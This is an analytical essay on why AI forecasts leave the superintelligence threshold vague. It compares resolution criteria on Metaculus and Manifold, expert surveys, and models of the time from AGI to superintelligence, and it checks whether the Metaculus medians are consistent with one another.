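# Why AI timeline forecasts leave the superintelligence threshold unspecified, and how it could be made measurable

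## How precisely do forecasts define AGI and superintelligence?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that roughly matches people across most cognitive tasks, while superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds them across virtually all such tasks. Researchers, forecasting platforms and AI companies publish forecasts of when each will arrive, and governments and investors plan around the dates. These dates are useful only if people can tell when the event has happened. Some AGI forecasts state conditions that anyone could look up and apply, but most superintelligence forecasts define it only with a short phrase.

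A forecasting question is a question about a future event that many people answer with probabilities or dates. On Metaculus, a website that runs thousands of these questions, users gain or lose points according to how well they forecast. Before the site can award points, someone has to "resolve" the question by deciding whether the event happened and on what date. The question's author writes the conditions for this decision, called resolution criteria, and the person or panel that applies them is called the resolver.

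A forecast of an AI capability needs a threshold, the level at which a system counts as having that capability. Most thresholds include a baseline, the human performance the system is compared with, and some also include a margin, how far above the baseline the system must be. In 2016 Katja Grace, who leads a project on AI forecasting, asked 352 AI researchers to date 32 milestones, and Scott Alexander later graded their answers in *Through a Glass Darkly*. The milestones included translating as well as a fluent human who is not an expert and folding laundry as well as the best humans. These baselines are far apart, but the margin is zero for both because the system only has to match the human. Even for milestones this narrow, Alexander found it hard and subjective to say when AI had first reached them. Broader targets are even harder to judge. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General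 Intelligence When We See It?* points out that people who agree that AGI means matching humans at most tasks can still disagree about which tasks count and which humans set the standard.

The standard definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes an intellect that "greatly exceeds" human thinking in "virtually all" the fields that matter. This is too vague for resolving a forecast, though it suits a book about what such an intellect might do. "Greatly exceeds" has no number or unit, so if a system made half as many mistakes as the best radiologists, the definition wouldn't settle whether that margin was large enough. "Virtually all" is a proportion, but the definition doesn't list the fields to count. If a system beat everyone at law, chemistry and chess but lost to a good teacher at running a kindergarten, two forecasters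 could agree on all of those results and still resolve the question in opposite ways. The baseline is also unclear, since "human" could mean a typical adult or a leading expert. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, instead compares superintelligence with large organisations of people.

### Two AGI questions with a list of tests

Metaculus has gone furthest towards a precise threshold, in two questions that put a short list of tests in place of the idea of general intelligence. The easier one now concerns "weakly general AI". In its early version, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, the author conceded that AGI is difficult to define precisely and then asked for a single system that could do four things, all of them easy for a typical college-educated person:

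- Reliably pass a Turing test (a conversation in which judges try to tell a machine from a person) of the type that would win the silver award in the Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots.
- Score 90% or more on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that a reader works out by common sense.
- Reach the 75th percentile of human students, which was 600 points in 2016, on the full mathematics section of an SAT exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data.
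- Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the ordinary controls, and explore all 24 rooms on less than 100 hours of play.

The harder question is about the "first general AI system". Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*, a copy of the question on a site where people bet play money, has these items:

- Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio files, in which the judges ask difficult questions and do their best to unmask the machine.
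- Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, given suitable robot hardware and instructions that a person could read.
- Answer at least 75% of the questions correctly in every subject, and 90% on average, in a question-and-answer dataset by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and colleagues.
- Solve at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in a benchmark called APPS, with one answer per problem and no picking the best of several.

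The author requires only that some humans can do these items, so the baseline is no longer the typical graduate. Neither list sets a margin above human performance.

An outsider could check most of these criteria, such as a score of 90%. The Turing tests are an exception because they need judgement, and in the harder question Metaculus' administrators decide whether a given test was well designed. The rules for resolving the questions are looser. For both questions, a "confident credible statement" from a system's developers is enough, with no public demonstration, and if the matter is in dispute, the question's author and two AI experts of his choosing can settle it by majority vote.

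A system could meet every item in the Metaculus question without being general. To guard against this, Metaculus requires a "unified" system, integrated enough to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or report its progress in the game. This excludes four specialist programs combined into one, but not a single network trained on exactly these four kinds of task, although the caps on SAT exams and hours of play make that harder. A defender of the question can reply that the tasks differ so much that a single system able to do them all would almost certainly be able to do much else.

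One item's history counts against that reply. The Winograd schemas were designed so that statistics gathered from large bodies of text would not be enough to solve them, but according to the OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1*, statistical methods did far better on the existing test set than people had expected. Metaculus requires a "robust" version, which helps. But the experts who chose the test as a sign of understanding were wrong about what it took to pass, and the same could be true of the other items.

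The Manifold market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* will resolve to "too weak" unless its creator feels comfortable calling the system that passes the Metaculus question's four tests AGI. Even with itemised tests, whether the system counts as AGI therefore depends on how one person feels about it. The price has stood at 76% for "too weak", but the market holds less than 200 units of play money, so this reflects only a few people's opinions.

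### How much the wording matters

Surveys of AI researchers suggest that loose definitions do harm, because forecasters have different events in mind when they read different wordings. Grace asked for the date of human-level AI in two ways. One question defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the time "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other, which came after a series of questions about particular occupations, asked when all occupations would be fully automatable, meaning that for any occupation machines "could be built" to do the work better and more cheaply. Alexander reports that Grace regarded these as two ways of asking the same thing, in order to see how much the framing mattered. In 2016, the median date by which respondents gave even odds was 2061 for HLMI and 2138 for full automation.

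The gap between the two dates narrowed in the next survey but remained large. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, gives the 2023 survey's medians as 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for the automation of every occupation, 69 years apart. Grace's project, AI Impacts, collected answers for the next round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026), a Hungarian news report on that round, gives 2042 and 2098, 56 years apart. Grace's team says it does not know why the difference is so large, though definitions and framing may explain part of it. The team analysed 1,580 replies to almost 20,000 invitations, and thinks that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented. This is a good reason to be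 wary of the dates, but it does much less to explain the gap, because both dates came from the same pool of researchers.

Sarma and colleagues suggest that full automation comes later because it requires economic deployment as well as capability. But Grace's wording, "could be built", describes what is possible, so a machine that nobody has bought would satisfy it. The RAND review, which language models largely drafted and the researchers then checked, also uses HLMI in two senses. In one place it means machines that outperform humans at every task, and in another it means machines that do most professions at least as well as a typical human. The second definition, which comes from an older survey, is a much lower bar. If a careful review of the problems with definitions can mix up the two, readers who see only the headline date are unlikely to know which one it refers to.

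Read literally, Grace's HLMI definition already describes a machine well above human level, since a machine that does every task better than human workers exceeds people in every field. It differs from Bostrom's superintelligence only in that Bostrom's must "greatly" exceed people, and neither of the survey's two dates includes such a margin.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the 2026 round of its standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). For its AGI dates, a system must be better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median panelist gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median year was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters.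 In principle, a tester could sample the professionals in an occupation to find the 90th percentile. But requiring every occupation is strict, since a single difficult one would delay the date, and the panelists' agreement, not a test, determines whether AGI has arrived. The institute's summary of the round does not cover superintelligence.

### AGI is less settled, and superintelligence less neglected, than it seems

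AGI has no single precise definition. Individual forecasting questions define it precisely, but their definitions disagree. Sarma and colleagues treat AGI as a family of related concepts, including AI that does most economically valuable work at or above human level, AI that automates nearly all of AI research, and AI that brings about a change as large as the Industrial Revolution. Another definition on their list scores systems against a well-educated adult in ten areas of cognition, and gives GPT-4 27% and GPT-5 57%. Some forecasters also date the moment a capability first exists inside a company, while others date when people use it widely or when it visibly changes the economy. A researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 might therefore both be right.

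Sarma and colleagues argue that platforms necessarily narrow the target when they choose conditions that someone can verify, and that a narrower target is easier to reach and so probably produces earlier dates. They put the Metaculus median for AGI at about 2033 in early 2026, when the newest survey median they had for HLMI was 2047. Some of that difference must be real disagreement, since different people answered at different times, but the medians alone don't show how much comes from the definitions.

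Forecasts made outside the platforms tend to define their terms less precisely. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts by group, lists an unclear definition as a weakness of the predictions that AI company leaders made in January 2025. FutureSearch tracks individual forecasters under a common definition (most purely cognitive labour is automatable at better quality, speed and cost than humans offer) and admits that this is a stretch for some of them. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026*, the same person often uses different definitions at different times, so a change in their date may not reflect a change of mind. Alexander is more precise than most. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gives it even odds by 2034. A few paragraphs later, he imagines an AI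 that becomes "superintelligent" at managing its own spread through the economy, but he does not define the word.

Other forecasters do define superintelligence. The AI Futures Project, a group that models AI timelines, measures it by how far a system exceeds the best humans. In early October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about both thresholds, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* gives the definitions. AGI was a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Superintelligence was a system that considerably surpasses the best human experts across a wide range of intellectual fields. This definition has all the difficulties of Bostrom's, with "considerably" in place of "greatly" and "a wide range" in place of "virtually all".

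The Cybernews answers suggest that people apply definitions of this kind very differently. Of the researchers, 22.3% said that AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 3.9% thought it impossible. On superintelligence, 5.9% (about six people) said that it already exists, while 12.7% thought it might take more than 25 years. Part of this disagreement is about what current systems can do. But these specialists were judging the same systems by the same one-sentence definition, and they still disagreed about whether the event had already happened. A resolver with only that definition would be no better able to decide.

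A definition of AGI can set a high baseline and still be imprecise. The AI Futures Project defines AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but a reader of its blog objected that "virtually" still needed to be replaced with conditions an observer can check. Metaculus leaves superintelligence out of its two AGI questions and covers it in companion questions, which appear beside *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* and ask how many months after weak AGI superintelligence will arrive. The table compares the main forecasts.

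| Forecast | AGI, or nearest equivalent | Superintelligence | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system passes four tests that a typical graduate finds easy | Left to companion questions | AGI: mostly. The Turing test needs judges |
| Manifold's copy of Metaculus' "first general AI system" | One system passes four harder tests, including a model-building task | No definition in this question | AGI: mostly. Administrators vet the Turing test |
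| AI Impacts survey, via Portfolio | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | Neither headline date concerns it | No. There is no list of tasks |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | Better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Not among the topics in its summary | AGI: partly. The baseline is exact, but panelists' agreement decides |
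| AI Futures Project | At least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Defined by distance above the best humans | Not as worded. "Virtually all" is open |
| Cybernews survey, via Playtech | A wide range of intellectual tasks at the level of a well-trained person | Considerably above the best experts in a wide range of fields | No, for either threshold |
| Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten | Able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | Mentioned without a definition | AGI: partly. The share is exact, but there is no test of ability to do a job |

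## Does the threshold matter if superintelligence follows AGI quickly?

One argument for leaving superintelligence vague is that if AI takes over AI research and improves itself quickly, it will pass every reasonable threshold for superintelligence within a few months of reaching human level. Two people who disagree about what "greatly exceeds" means would then still name the same year, and only the AGI date would need careful forecasting. Whether this argument holds depends on the length of the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from about human level to superintelligence.

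The argument comes from the idea of an intelligence explosion, which *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) traces to the mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965 Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine than people could, and the new one could design a better one still. Good started from superintelligence, so his argument doesn't cover how long it takes to get there from human level. Later versions start lower, such as the one in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), where AI of roughly human level creates something more intelligent, which then does the same. Only this version implies that superintelligence follows AGI quickly, and it also assumes that machines about as good as human researchers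 would speed up research a great deal.

AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes such a fast transition in detail. Eli Lifland, who worked on it, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that its AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence in about a year. If events went that way, a vague threshold would make a forecast wrong by a few months at most.

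Superintelligence comes after AGI by definition, but this order gives only an earliest date for it, since it could follow AGI by a week or by a century. The order is therefore not a good reason to leave superintelligence undated until AGI is in sight. It can also be relied on only when both definitions come from the same source. The Forecasting Research Institute's AGI has to meet its standard in every mainly non-physical occupation, while Müller and Bostrom asked about machines that greatly surpass every human in "most professions". A system that greatly surpassed every human in most professions but was poor at one office job would be superintelligent by Müller and Bostrom's definition but not yet AGI by the institute's.

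### How long did experts expect the gap to be?

In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom sent a short questionnaire to about 550 people in four groups and received 170 replies. They defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as needing only to match a typical human in most professions. They asked respondents to assume that HLMI will exist at some point, and to give the probability that, within 2 years and within 30 years of it, there would be machine intelligence that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions".

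The table gives each group's median answers. The last column converts them into a typical waiting time, assuming superintelligence is equally likely to arrive in each year after HLMI if it hasn't already. A 75% chance of arrival within 30 years leaves a 25% chance that it hasn't arrived, which is half of a half, so the chance of still waiting halves every 15 years.

| Group | Replies | Within 2 years | Within 30 years | Implied median gap |
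|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 10% | 60% | 23 years |
| Participants in two conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 15% | 90% | 9 years |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 5% | 55% | 26 years |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 5% | 50% | 30 years |
| All | 170 of 549 | 10% | 75% | 15 years |

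The two-year answers are fairly consistent with this. For the whole sample, a 10% chance within two years implies a median gap of 13 years, close to the 15 years from the other answer. No group thought a fast takeoff likely, and even the AGI enthusiasts gave only a 15% chance of a gap of two years or less.

Müller and Bostrom conclude that experts expect superintelligence less than 30 years after HLMI. That is true of the whole sample, but 72 of the 170 replies came from the AGI conferences, which they had organised or hosted. The most cited authors gave only even odds of superintelligence within that time.

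HLMI only has to match a typical human, so part of the gap is the time it takes to get from typical human ability to the best. A forecaster who defines AGI as matching top experts would date it later and should expect a shorter gap. The question also lets respondents decide what "greatly" means. Someone who took it to mean a clear lead over the best human would give a higher probability than someone who imagined a machine as far above people as people are above mice, even if they expected the same course of events. So the survey can't separate disagreement about the speed of progress from disagreement about the threshold.

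Müller and Bostrom also report an older poll of 21 participants in a 2009 conference on AGI, who were asked about levels within the human range. The median dates were 2030 for passing a third-grade school exam, 2040 for passing a Turing test and 2045 for research worthy of a Nobel Prize. These respondents were sympathetic to AGI, yet they expected AI to take 15 years to cross that range. Someone who believes in fast takeoff can answer that the intelligence explosion starts only at the top of the range, once AI is good at research.

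### Moving the threshold in a model

We can use Burtsev's mathematical model of AI progress to work out how much a misplaced threshold affects a forecast. He measures capability, *x*, by how far AI has cut the resources needed for a fixed set of tasks at fixed quality. Today's AI is at 0 on his scale, and the limit of the current approach to research is at 1. He places AGI at 0.50 and ASI (his term for superintelligence) at 0.80, and calls both positions illustrative.

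Without self-improvement, progress slows as AI nears the limit:

dx/dt = r(1 − x)²

Here *r* is the basic productivity of research. Dividing by (1 − x)² and integrating from x = 0 at t = 0 gives

x/(1 − x) = rt

AI therefore reaches 0.50 at time 1/*r*, since 0.5/0.5 is 1, and 0.80 at 4/*r*. Burtsev sets *r* to 1/24 per year, which puts AGI in 2050, in line with recent surveys. Superintelligence then arrives 72 years later, in 2122.

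Suppose another forecaster sets a slightly higher threshold for superintelligence, at 0.90. The left side of the equation becomes 0.9/0.1, or 9, so the date moves to 9/r. The gap after AGI grows from 3/r to 8/r, or from 72 years to 192. Raising the AGI threshold by the same amount, from 0.50 to 0.60, delays AGI by only 12 years. In this scenario, moving the superintelligence threshold, which forecasters leave vague, shifts its date ten times as much as moving the AGI threshold shifts the date of AGI.

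Burtsev adds self-improvement by multiplying the speed of progress by a factor that grows exponentially with AI's capability half a year earlier, because he assumes an improvement takes that long to feed back into research. A parameter, *a*, sets the strength of this feedback. Only half of the gain takes effect at first, because people still have to test the AI's work and build it into the next system, but this share rises towards the whole as AI improves.

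The next table gives his results in years from 2026. He did not run the model with superintelligence at 0.90, so the last column is an approximate solution of his equations for that threshold, using his settings.

| Strength of self-improvement (*a*) | AGI at 0.50 | Superintelligence at 0.80 | Gap | Gap if superintelligence is at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.00 | 96.00 | 72.00 | 192 |
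| 0.5 | 21.35 | 74.13 | 52.79 | about 134 |
| 3 | 12.90 | 24.73 | 11.83 | about 23 |
| 6 | 8.40 | 11.08 | 2.69 | about 4 |
| 15 | 4.50 | 4.95 | 0.45 | about 0.6 |

Moving the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 delays superintelligence by 120 years with no self-improvement, about 11 years when *a* is 3, and about eight weeks when *a* is 15. The fast-takeoff argument therefore holds when feedback is strong enough, because two people can then disagree widely about what superintelligence means and still nearly agree on its date.

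The same table also suggests that an AGI date is not enough. Weak self-improvement (*a* = 0.5) brings AGI forward by less than three years, well within the error of any current forecast, but it brings superintelligence forward by about 22. Two forecasters who agreed almost exactly on AGI could therefore be two decades apart on superintelligence. Burtsev also compares different ways of organising AI research, and the one that reaches AGI sooner can reach superintelligence later. AGI arrives after 9.0 years and superintelligence after 13.4 when rival blocs compete and share little, compared with 9.8 and 12.6 years when many groups share their results openly.

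### What the speed of self-improvement leaves out

In Burtsev's model, self-improvement can run out. He compares how much each gain adds to later research with how much harder further progress becomes. If the ratio is above 1, small gains grow from one generation of AI to the next, and if it is below 1, they fade. The ratio doesn't have to cross 1 at human level. In the run where *a* is 3, it rises just above 1 and falls back well before AGI. In every run it eventually falls below 1, because progress gets harder without bound as *x* approaches its limit.

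A fast takeoff may therefore not cross every reasonable threshold at once, because it crosses only those below the level at which it stalls. If a strict forecaster set the superintelligence threshold at 1 or higher, AI in this model would not reach it, however fast it passed 0.80, until a new research approach raised the limit. Burtsev expects that such breakthroughs could happen and produce several separate bursts of progress. Superintelligence might then arrive in the first burst under a modest threshold, but not until the next under a stricter one.

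A hardware shortage could also delay superintelligence after AGI. Burtsev considers a case in which superintelligence needs 100 times as much computing power as AGI, and the available computing power grows at a rate of 0.25 a year. If the world had eight times the computing power AGI needs when AGI becomes possible, building the rest would still take about ten years, even if the software could make the jump in six months. He chose these numbers for illustration, and the wait would be less than four years if computing power doubled every year. But fast software progress alone is not enough to show that superintelligence would follow AGI quickly, unless the hardware already exists or AI can design its way around the shortage.

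The model measures capability on a single scale, but much of the difficulty in defining superintelligence comes from the number of fields it covers. Burtsev describes *x* as a local measure of research capability, not a universal measure of intelligence. An AI's ability to do AI research could grow explosively while its ability to teach kindergarten remained average. A fast takeoff therefore makes the dates coincide only for people who disagree about how far AI must exceed humans. If people disagree about how many fields count as "virtually all", their dates could still be years apart, depending on how quickly skill at research turns into skill at everything else.

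### How likely is a fast takeoff?

The AI Futures Project has tried to estimate probabilities for the speed of this transition. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates the automation of AI research in stages, timed from the arrival of the "automated coder", an AI that can replace the whole coding staff of a leading AI company. AI then matches the best researchers in "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run and learning from them. The last stage is ASI, which the project measures against the lead that the best humans have over the median professional.

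After coding is automated, the speed of takeoff depends mostly on whether AI's research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. With Lifland's median settings, it doesn't improve quite fast enough. If research taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of AI's speed-up of research would take 20% longer than the one before. The doublings get shorter in 38% of the simulations, and these produce most of the fast takeoffs. In some of the others, the acceleration fades, and superintelligence arrives only once more computing power is available.

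Lifland published both the model's estimate of the time from automated coder to ASI and his own estimate, which adjusts for what the model leaves out.

| Time from automated coder to ASI | Model | Lifland's adjusted view |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| Less than 3 years | 43% | 60% |
| 3 years or more | 57% | 40% |

He expects a faster takeoff than the model predicts, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip design and manufacturing and on the rest of the economy, which might remove the hardware shortage described above. He also thinks AI companies could switch to research that needs more labour and fewer experiments. These are judgements, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, says in the same post that he trusts the model less on takeoff speed than on the date of AGI.

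In the AXRP interview, Lifland gives a median of two years from automated coder to superintelligence, and an 80th percentile of about ten. These periods are longer than the gap after AGI because they start when coding is automated. His median time from automated coder to AI that matches top experts, which the project treats as AGI, is about 1.25 years, but his median dates for those two milestones are three years apart. A few scenarios with very long delays push the later date back without changing the typical gap much, so subtracting one median date from another doesn't give a forecaster's expected takeoff time.

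The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts in 2026, mostly by changing when takeoff begins. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for AI that matches top experts also moved about a year and a half earlier. The project's next update changed the takeoff itself. The model now includes the time it takes to train a new system before anyone can benefit from better software, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely and the whole takeoff somewhat slower. In the same update, Lifland raised his estimate of how quickly AI acquires research taste, which has the opposite effect.

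These forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, but governments might not allow that. In *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project recommends but does not predict, American and Chinese policy delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. A policy like this would deliberately lengthen the gap between AGI and superintelligence, and the officials in charge would need to know what counts as superintelligence.

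Expecting a short gap can also lead people to use "AGI" and "superintelligence" interchangeably. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, sees a substantial chance of superintelligence in 2027, which he describes as AI that can fully automate AI research or even do all digital tasks. The AI Futures Project, his source for those descriptions, applies them to milestones that come before ASI. The difference would be harmless if the remaining steps took a few months, but Lifland's figures imply a fair chance that they would take years. A reader who compared the two forecasts of "superintelligence" could therefore be comparing dates for events that are years apart.

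### The speeds at which the vagueness is harmless

One can judge the harm of a vague threshold by comparing it with forecasters' existing uncertainty about AGI. Burtsev cites a round of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel in which the experts' 25% and 75% dates for AGI were 2039 and 2065, a spread of 26 years.

If superintelligence follows AGI within a year, the vague threshold matters little to anyone who wants a rough arrival date, since a change of a few months is small compared with a spread of 26 years. Lifland gives a 30% chance of a takeoff this fast, measured from the automated coder. If the gap is one to three years, the vagueness still matters little for planning over decades, but it would matter to a company or ministry preparing for a particular year, and to a forecasting question with a deadline. Beyond three years, which Lifland thinks is 40% likely, the forecast depends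 heavily on the threshold. If the gap is close to the 9 to 30 years implied by the answers to Müller and Bostrom's survey, the choice of threshold could move the date as much as a real disagreement about the technology would.

The argument is also partly circular, because it dismisses the threshold on the grounds that the gap is short, but the length of the gap depends on the threshold. In Burtsev's run with *a* = 6, the gap is under three years if superintelligence is set at 0.80 and about four years if it is set at 0.90, so the choice of threshold determines whether the same takeoff meets Lifland's three-year cutoff. Lifland's probabilities apply to the project's own definition of ASI, and a stricter definition would lower them. The argument works only if the gap is short even for the strictest reasonable threshold, and nobody has estimated the chance of that.

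Even if superintelligence follows AGI quickly, the threshold matters for forecasts of the gap between them. In Burtsev's fastest run, moving the threshold delays superintelligence by only eight weeks, but this makes the gap a third longer. Someone forecasting the year of superintelligence could ignore the delay, but it matters for Metaculus' companion questions, which are about the gap itself.

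## What do forecasting platforms ask about the time from AGI to superintelligence?

Metaculus has two questions about the gap itself, and both count it in months from the first weak AGI. *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be* (Barnett, 2020) asks only about a "superintelligent oracle". *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (casens, 2021) is broader and asks about the first superintelligent AI. Below, they are the oracle question and the superintelligence question.

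### The definition in the superintelligence question

Metaculus's definition of superintelligence covers any task that people could do in 2021. The AI must do each one at least as well as the best humans in that field, but need not exceed them. This is easier than Bostrom's standard because it drops "greatly exceeds", but harder because it drops "virtually" and includes physical work. The examples are top-level e-sports and physical sport, preparing and serving food, psychotherapy, art, software and AI design, and discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. The definition is roughly what the AI Futures Project calls AGI, but it adds robots and allows no exceptions.

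Fixing the year at 2021 keeps the standard from rising. If mathematicians with AI assistants prove theorems in 2030 that nobody could have proved in 2021, the AI doesn't have to match them. However, a resolver in 2030 has to know how good the best people were in 2021. Records make that easy for sprinters and chess players, but there are no comparable records for therapists. The examples also use different baselines, since the software example requires professional-level ability, which is well below that of the best programmers.

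The AI can design other systems to do tasks for it, such as one robot that beats professional footballers and another that performs brain surgery. This answers the objection that no single body could be good at everything. But the wording only requires the AI to be able to design such systems, so a resolver might have to judge plans for a footballing robot that nobody had built.

Because an AI's abilities improve gradually, casens added a time limit. The AI counts as superintelligent if it can already do any given task, or could gain the ability in less than seven days, with internet access and with computing power and resources like those of other AIs of its time. This comes close to a usable test, because someone could name a task, wait a week and look at the result. One failure would show that the AI doesn't qualify. Successes are harder to interpret, because the list of tasks is open-ended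 and the definition doesn't say how many successes are enough.

The one-week limit matters most for physical tasks. An AI could probably learn a card game in a week, but building a robot cook from ordinary resources that quickly would be hard even for an excellent engineer. If the robot has to be built, sport and cooking are likely to be the last tasks an AI masters, so they would set the date. The date could come years earlier if a good design is enough. The definition also describes what an AI could do without outside constraints, so a model that its developer keeps offline could qualify untested.

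The question can resolve without anyone running such a test. A critic of a bet on the question quoted its rule for settling the date as "according to widespread media and historical consensus". Journalists are unlikely to check an AI against casens' definition before calling it superintelligent. They might use the word for a system that does brilliant science but can't cook, or avoid it for years after a system meets every condition. Historians may agree on a date before the question closes in 2150, but the answer is a number of months, and historians seldom date a gradual change that precisely.

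### How long do forecasters expect the gap to be?

An oracle, in Bostrom's terminology, is an AI that only answers questions. It needs no robots and could be ready sooner than a general superintelligence. Haifisch posed the question *Will an oracle superintelligence be developed before a general superintelligence?*, and by autumn 2024 the median probability among 149 forecasters that the oracle would come first was 77%.

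The remaining 23% may be reasonable. An AI could meet casens' definition by matching the best humans at every task, without giving better answers than any human. Someone who thinks a superintelligent oracle has to give better answers might expect the oracle to come second.

The table gives the medians in months. The range in brackets holds the middle half of the forecasters' combined probability.

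| Date | Superintelligence question | Forecasters | Oracle question | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November to December 2024 | 42.2 (12.1 to 141.6) | 283 | 19.7 (4.5 to 119) | 231 |
| Early 2025 | – | – | 19.1 (5.0 to 97.8) | 233 |
| July 2025 | 29.9 (8.2 to 120) | 320 | – | – |
| Late October 2025 | 32.8 (9.5 to 135) | 332 | 22.4 (5.0 to 159) | 240 |
| Later in 2026 | 28.1 (8.5 to 117) | 357 | – | – |

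The median for the superintelligence question fell by a third between the first and last readings, but this change is small compared with the disagreement. Even in the latest figures, from Metaculus, the middle half of the probability runs from about eight months to almost ten years. In July 2025 Metaculus also showed a 12.1% chance that the gap would be more than 600 months (50 years), the longest that forecasters could enter, and a 1.2% chance that it would be less than a day.

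These gaps are much shorter than the 15 years implied by the answers to Müller and Bostrom's survey. Metaculus forecasters expect a gap of two to three years, even though weak AGI is an easier starting point than the survey's HLMI, which should make the gap longer. The endpoints also differ, and the survey predates a decade of AI progress, so the comparison shows only how much general expectations have changed.

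The two Metaculus medians are also close together. In late 2024 forecasters expected the oracle about 22 months before superintelligence, and by October 2025 the difference was 10 months. Metaculus showed 21.2 months for the oracle at about the same time, so the difference depends a little on the day. If forecasters were applying casens' definition literally, AI would have to progress from answering questions to cooking, surgery and professional football in those 10 months. That is defensible if an AI oracle would solve robotics almost at once, but we would also see a short gap if many forecasters pictured superintelligence as a brilliant mind in a data centre and didn't consider physical skills.

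### Do the forecasts fit together?

At least some people can pass all the tests in Metaculus' harder AGI question, which asks about the "first general AI system". A superintelligence that can match the best humans at any task should pass them too, so it shouldn't arrive before the first general AI. Two details of the definitions could reverse that order, though neither seems likely to do so by several years. The general AI must be one unified system, while the superintelligence can rely on other systems that it designs, and the date for general AI is the date of a public announcement.

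The medians don't follow this order. On 30 October 2025, Metaculus's median date for weak AGI was 17 October 2027, and its median gap from there to superintelligence was 32.8 months. Together they imply superintelligence in July 2030, almost three years before the June 2033 median for the first general AI system. The 28 October figures imply superintelligence in June 2030.

People had noticed this kind of mismatch before. A LessWrong post, *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?*, subtracted the median date for weak AGI from the median date for general AI and got about 57 months, while the superintelligence question had a median of 25.82 months. On the Effective Altruism Forum, under *Do short timelines impact the tractability of 80k's advice?*, one commenter couldn't see how general AI could come 11 years after weak AGI if superintelligence came only about 10 months after it. Another replied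 that people had pointed out the inconsistency at least twice and it still remained.

| Figures | Weak AGI to general AI, by subtraction | Weak AGI to superintelligence, asked directly | Superintelligence ahead of general AI by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective Altruism Forum exchange | 11 years | about 10 months | about 10 years |
| LessWrong post | 57 months | 25.8 months | 31 months |
| Metaculus, October 2025 | 68 months | 32.8 months | 35 months |
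| Metaculus, later in 2026 | 38 months | 28.1 months | 10 months |

The mismatch has shrunk, mainly because the forecast date for general AI moved earlier. Longterm Wiki's copy of the Metaculus page shows a median of September 2032 in March 2026, and the median later moved to 8 November 2030.

The method behind the table is flawed, however, because medians don't generally add, just as Lifland's median dates couldn't be subtracted. Suppose a wait is equally likely to last one, two or ten years, and a second, independent wait has the same odds. Each has a median of two years, so adding the medians gives four. But the nine equally likely combinations total 2, 3, 3, 4, 11, 11, 12, 12 and 20 years, so the median total is 11. When both waits have long tails, at least one is likely to be long, which pushes the median total far above the sum of the medians.

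The Metaculus forecasts for both waits have long tails. In late October 2025, the middle 50% of the forecast for weak AGI ran from April 2026 to May 2031, and the range for the gap was wider. We can estimate how this affects the median date for superintelligence by assuming that the two waits are independent and that each has a lognormal distribution, fitted to the published quartiles. The median is then about June 2033, level with the median for general AI, rather than July 2030. A similar estimate from the later 2026 figures gives roughly early 2032, more than a year after general AI.

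If the two waits rise and fall together, their medians add, and the original mismatch comes back. They probably do to some extent, since someone who expects weak AGI to take decades is likely to expect slow progress afterwards. The real median should therefore lie between the two estimates. This means the latest Metaculus figures could be consistent, and the October 2025 figures were off by zero to three years. The 10-year mismatch on the Effective Altruism Forum is probably too large to explain this way.

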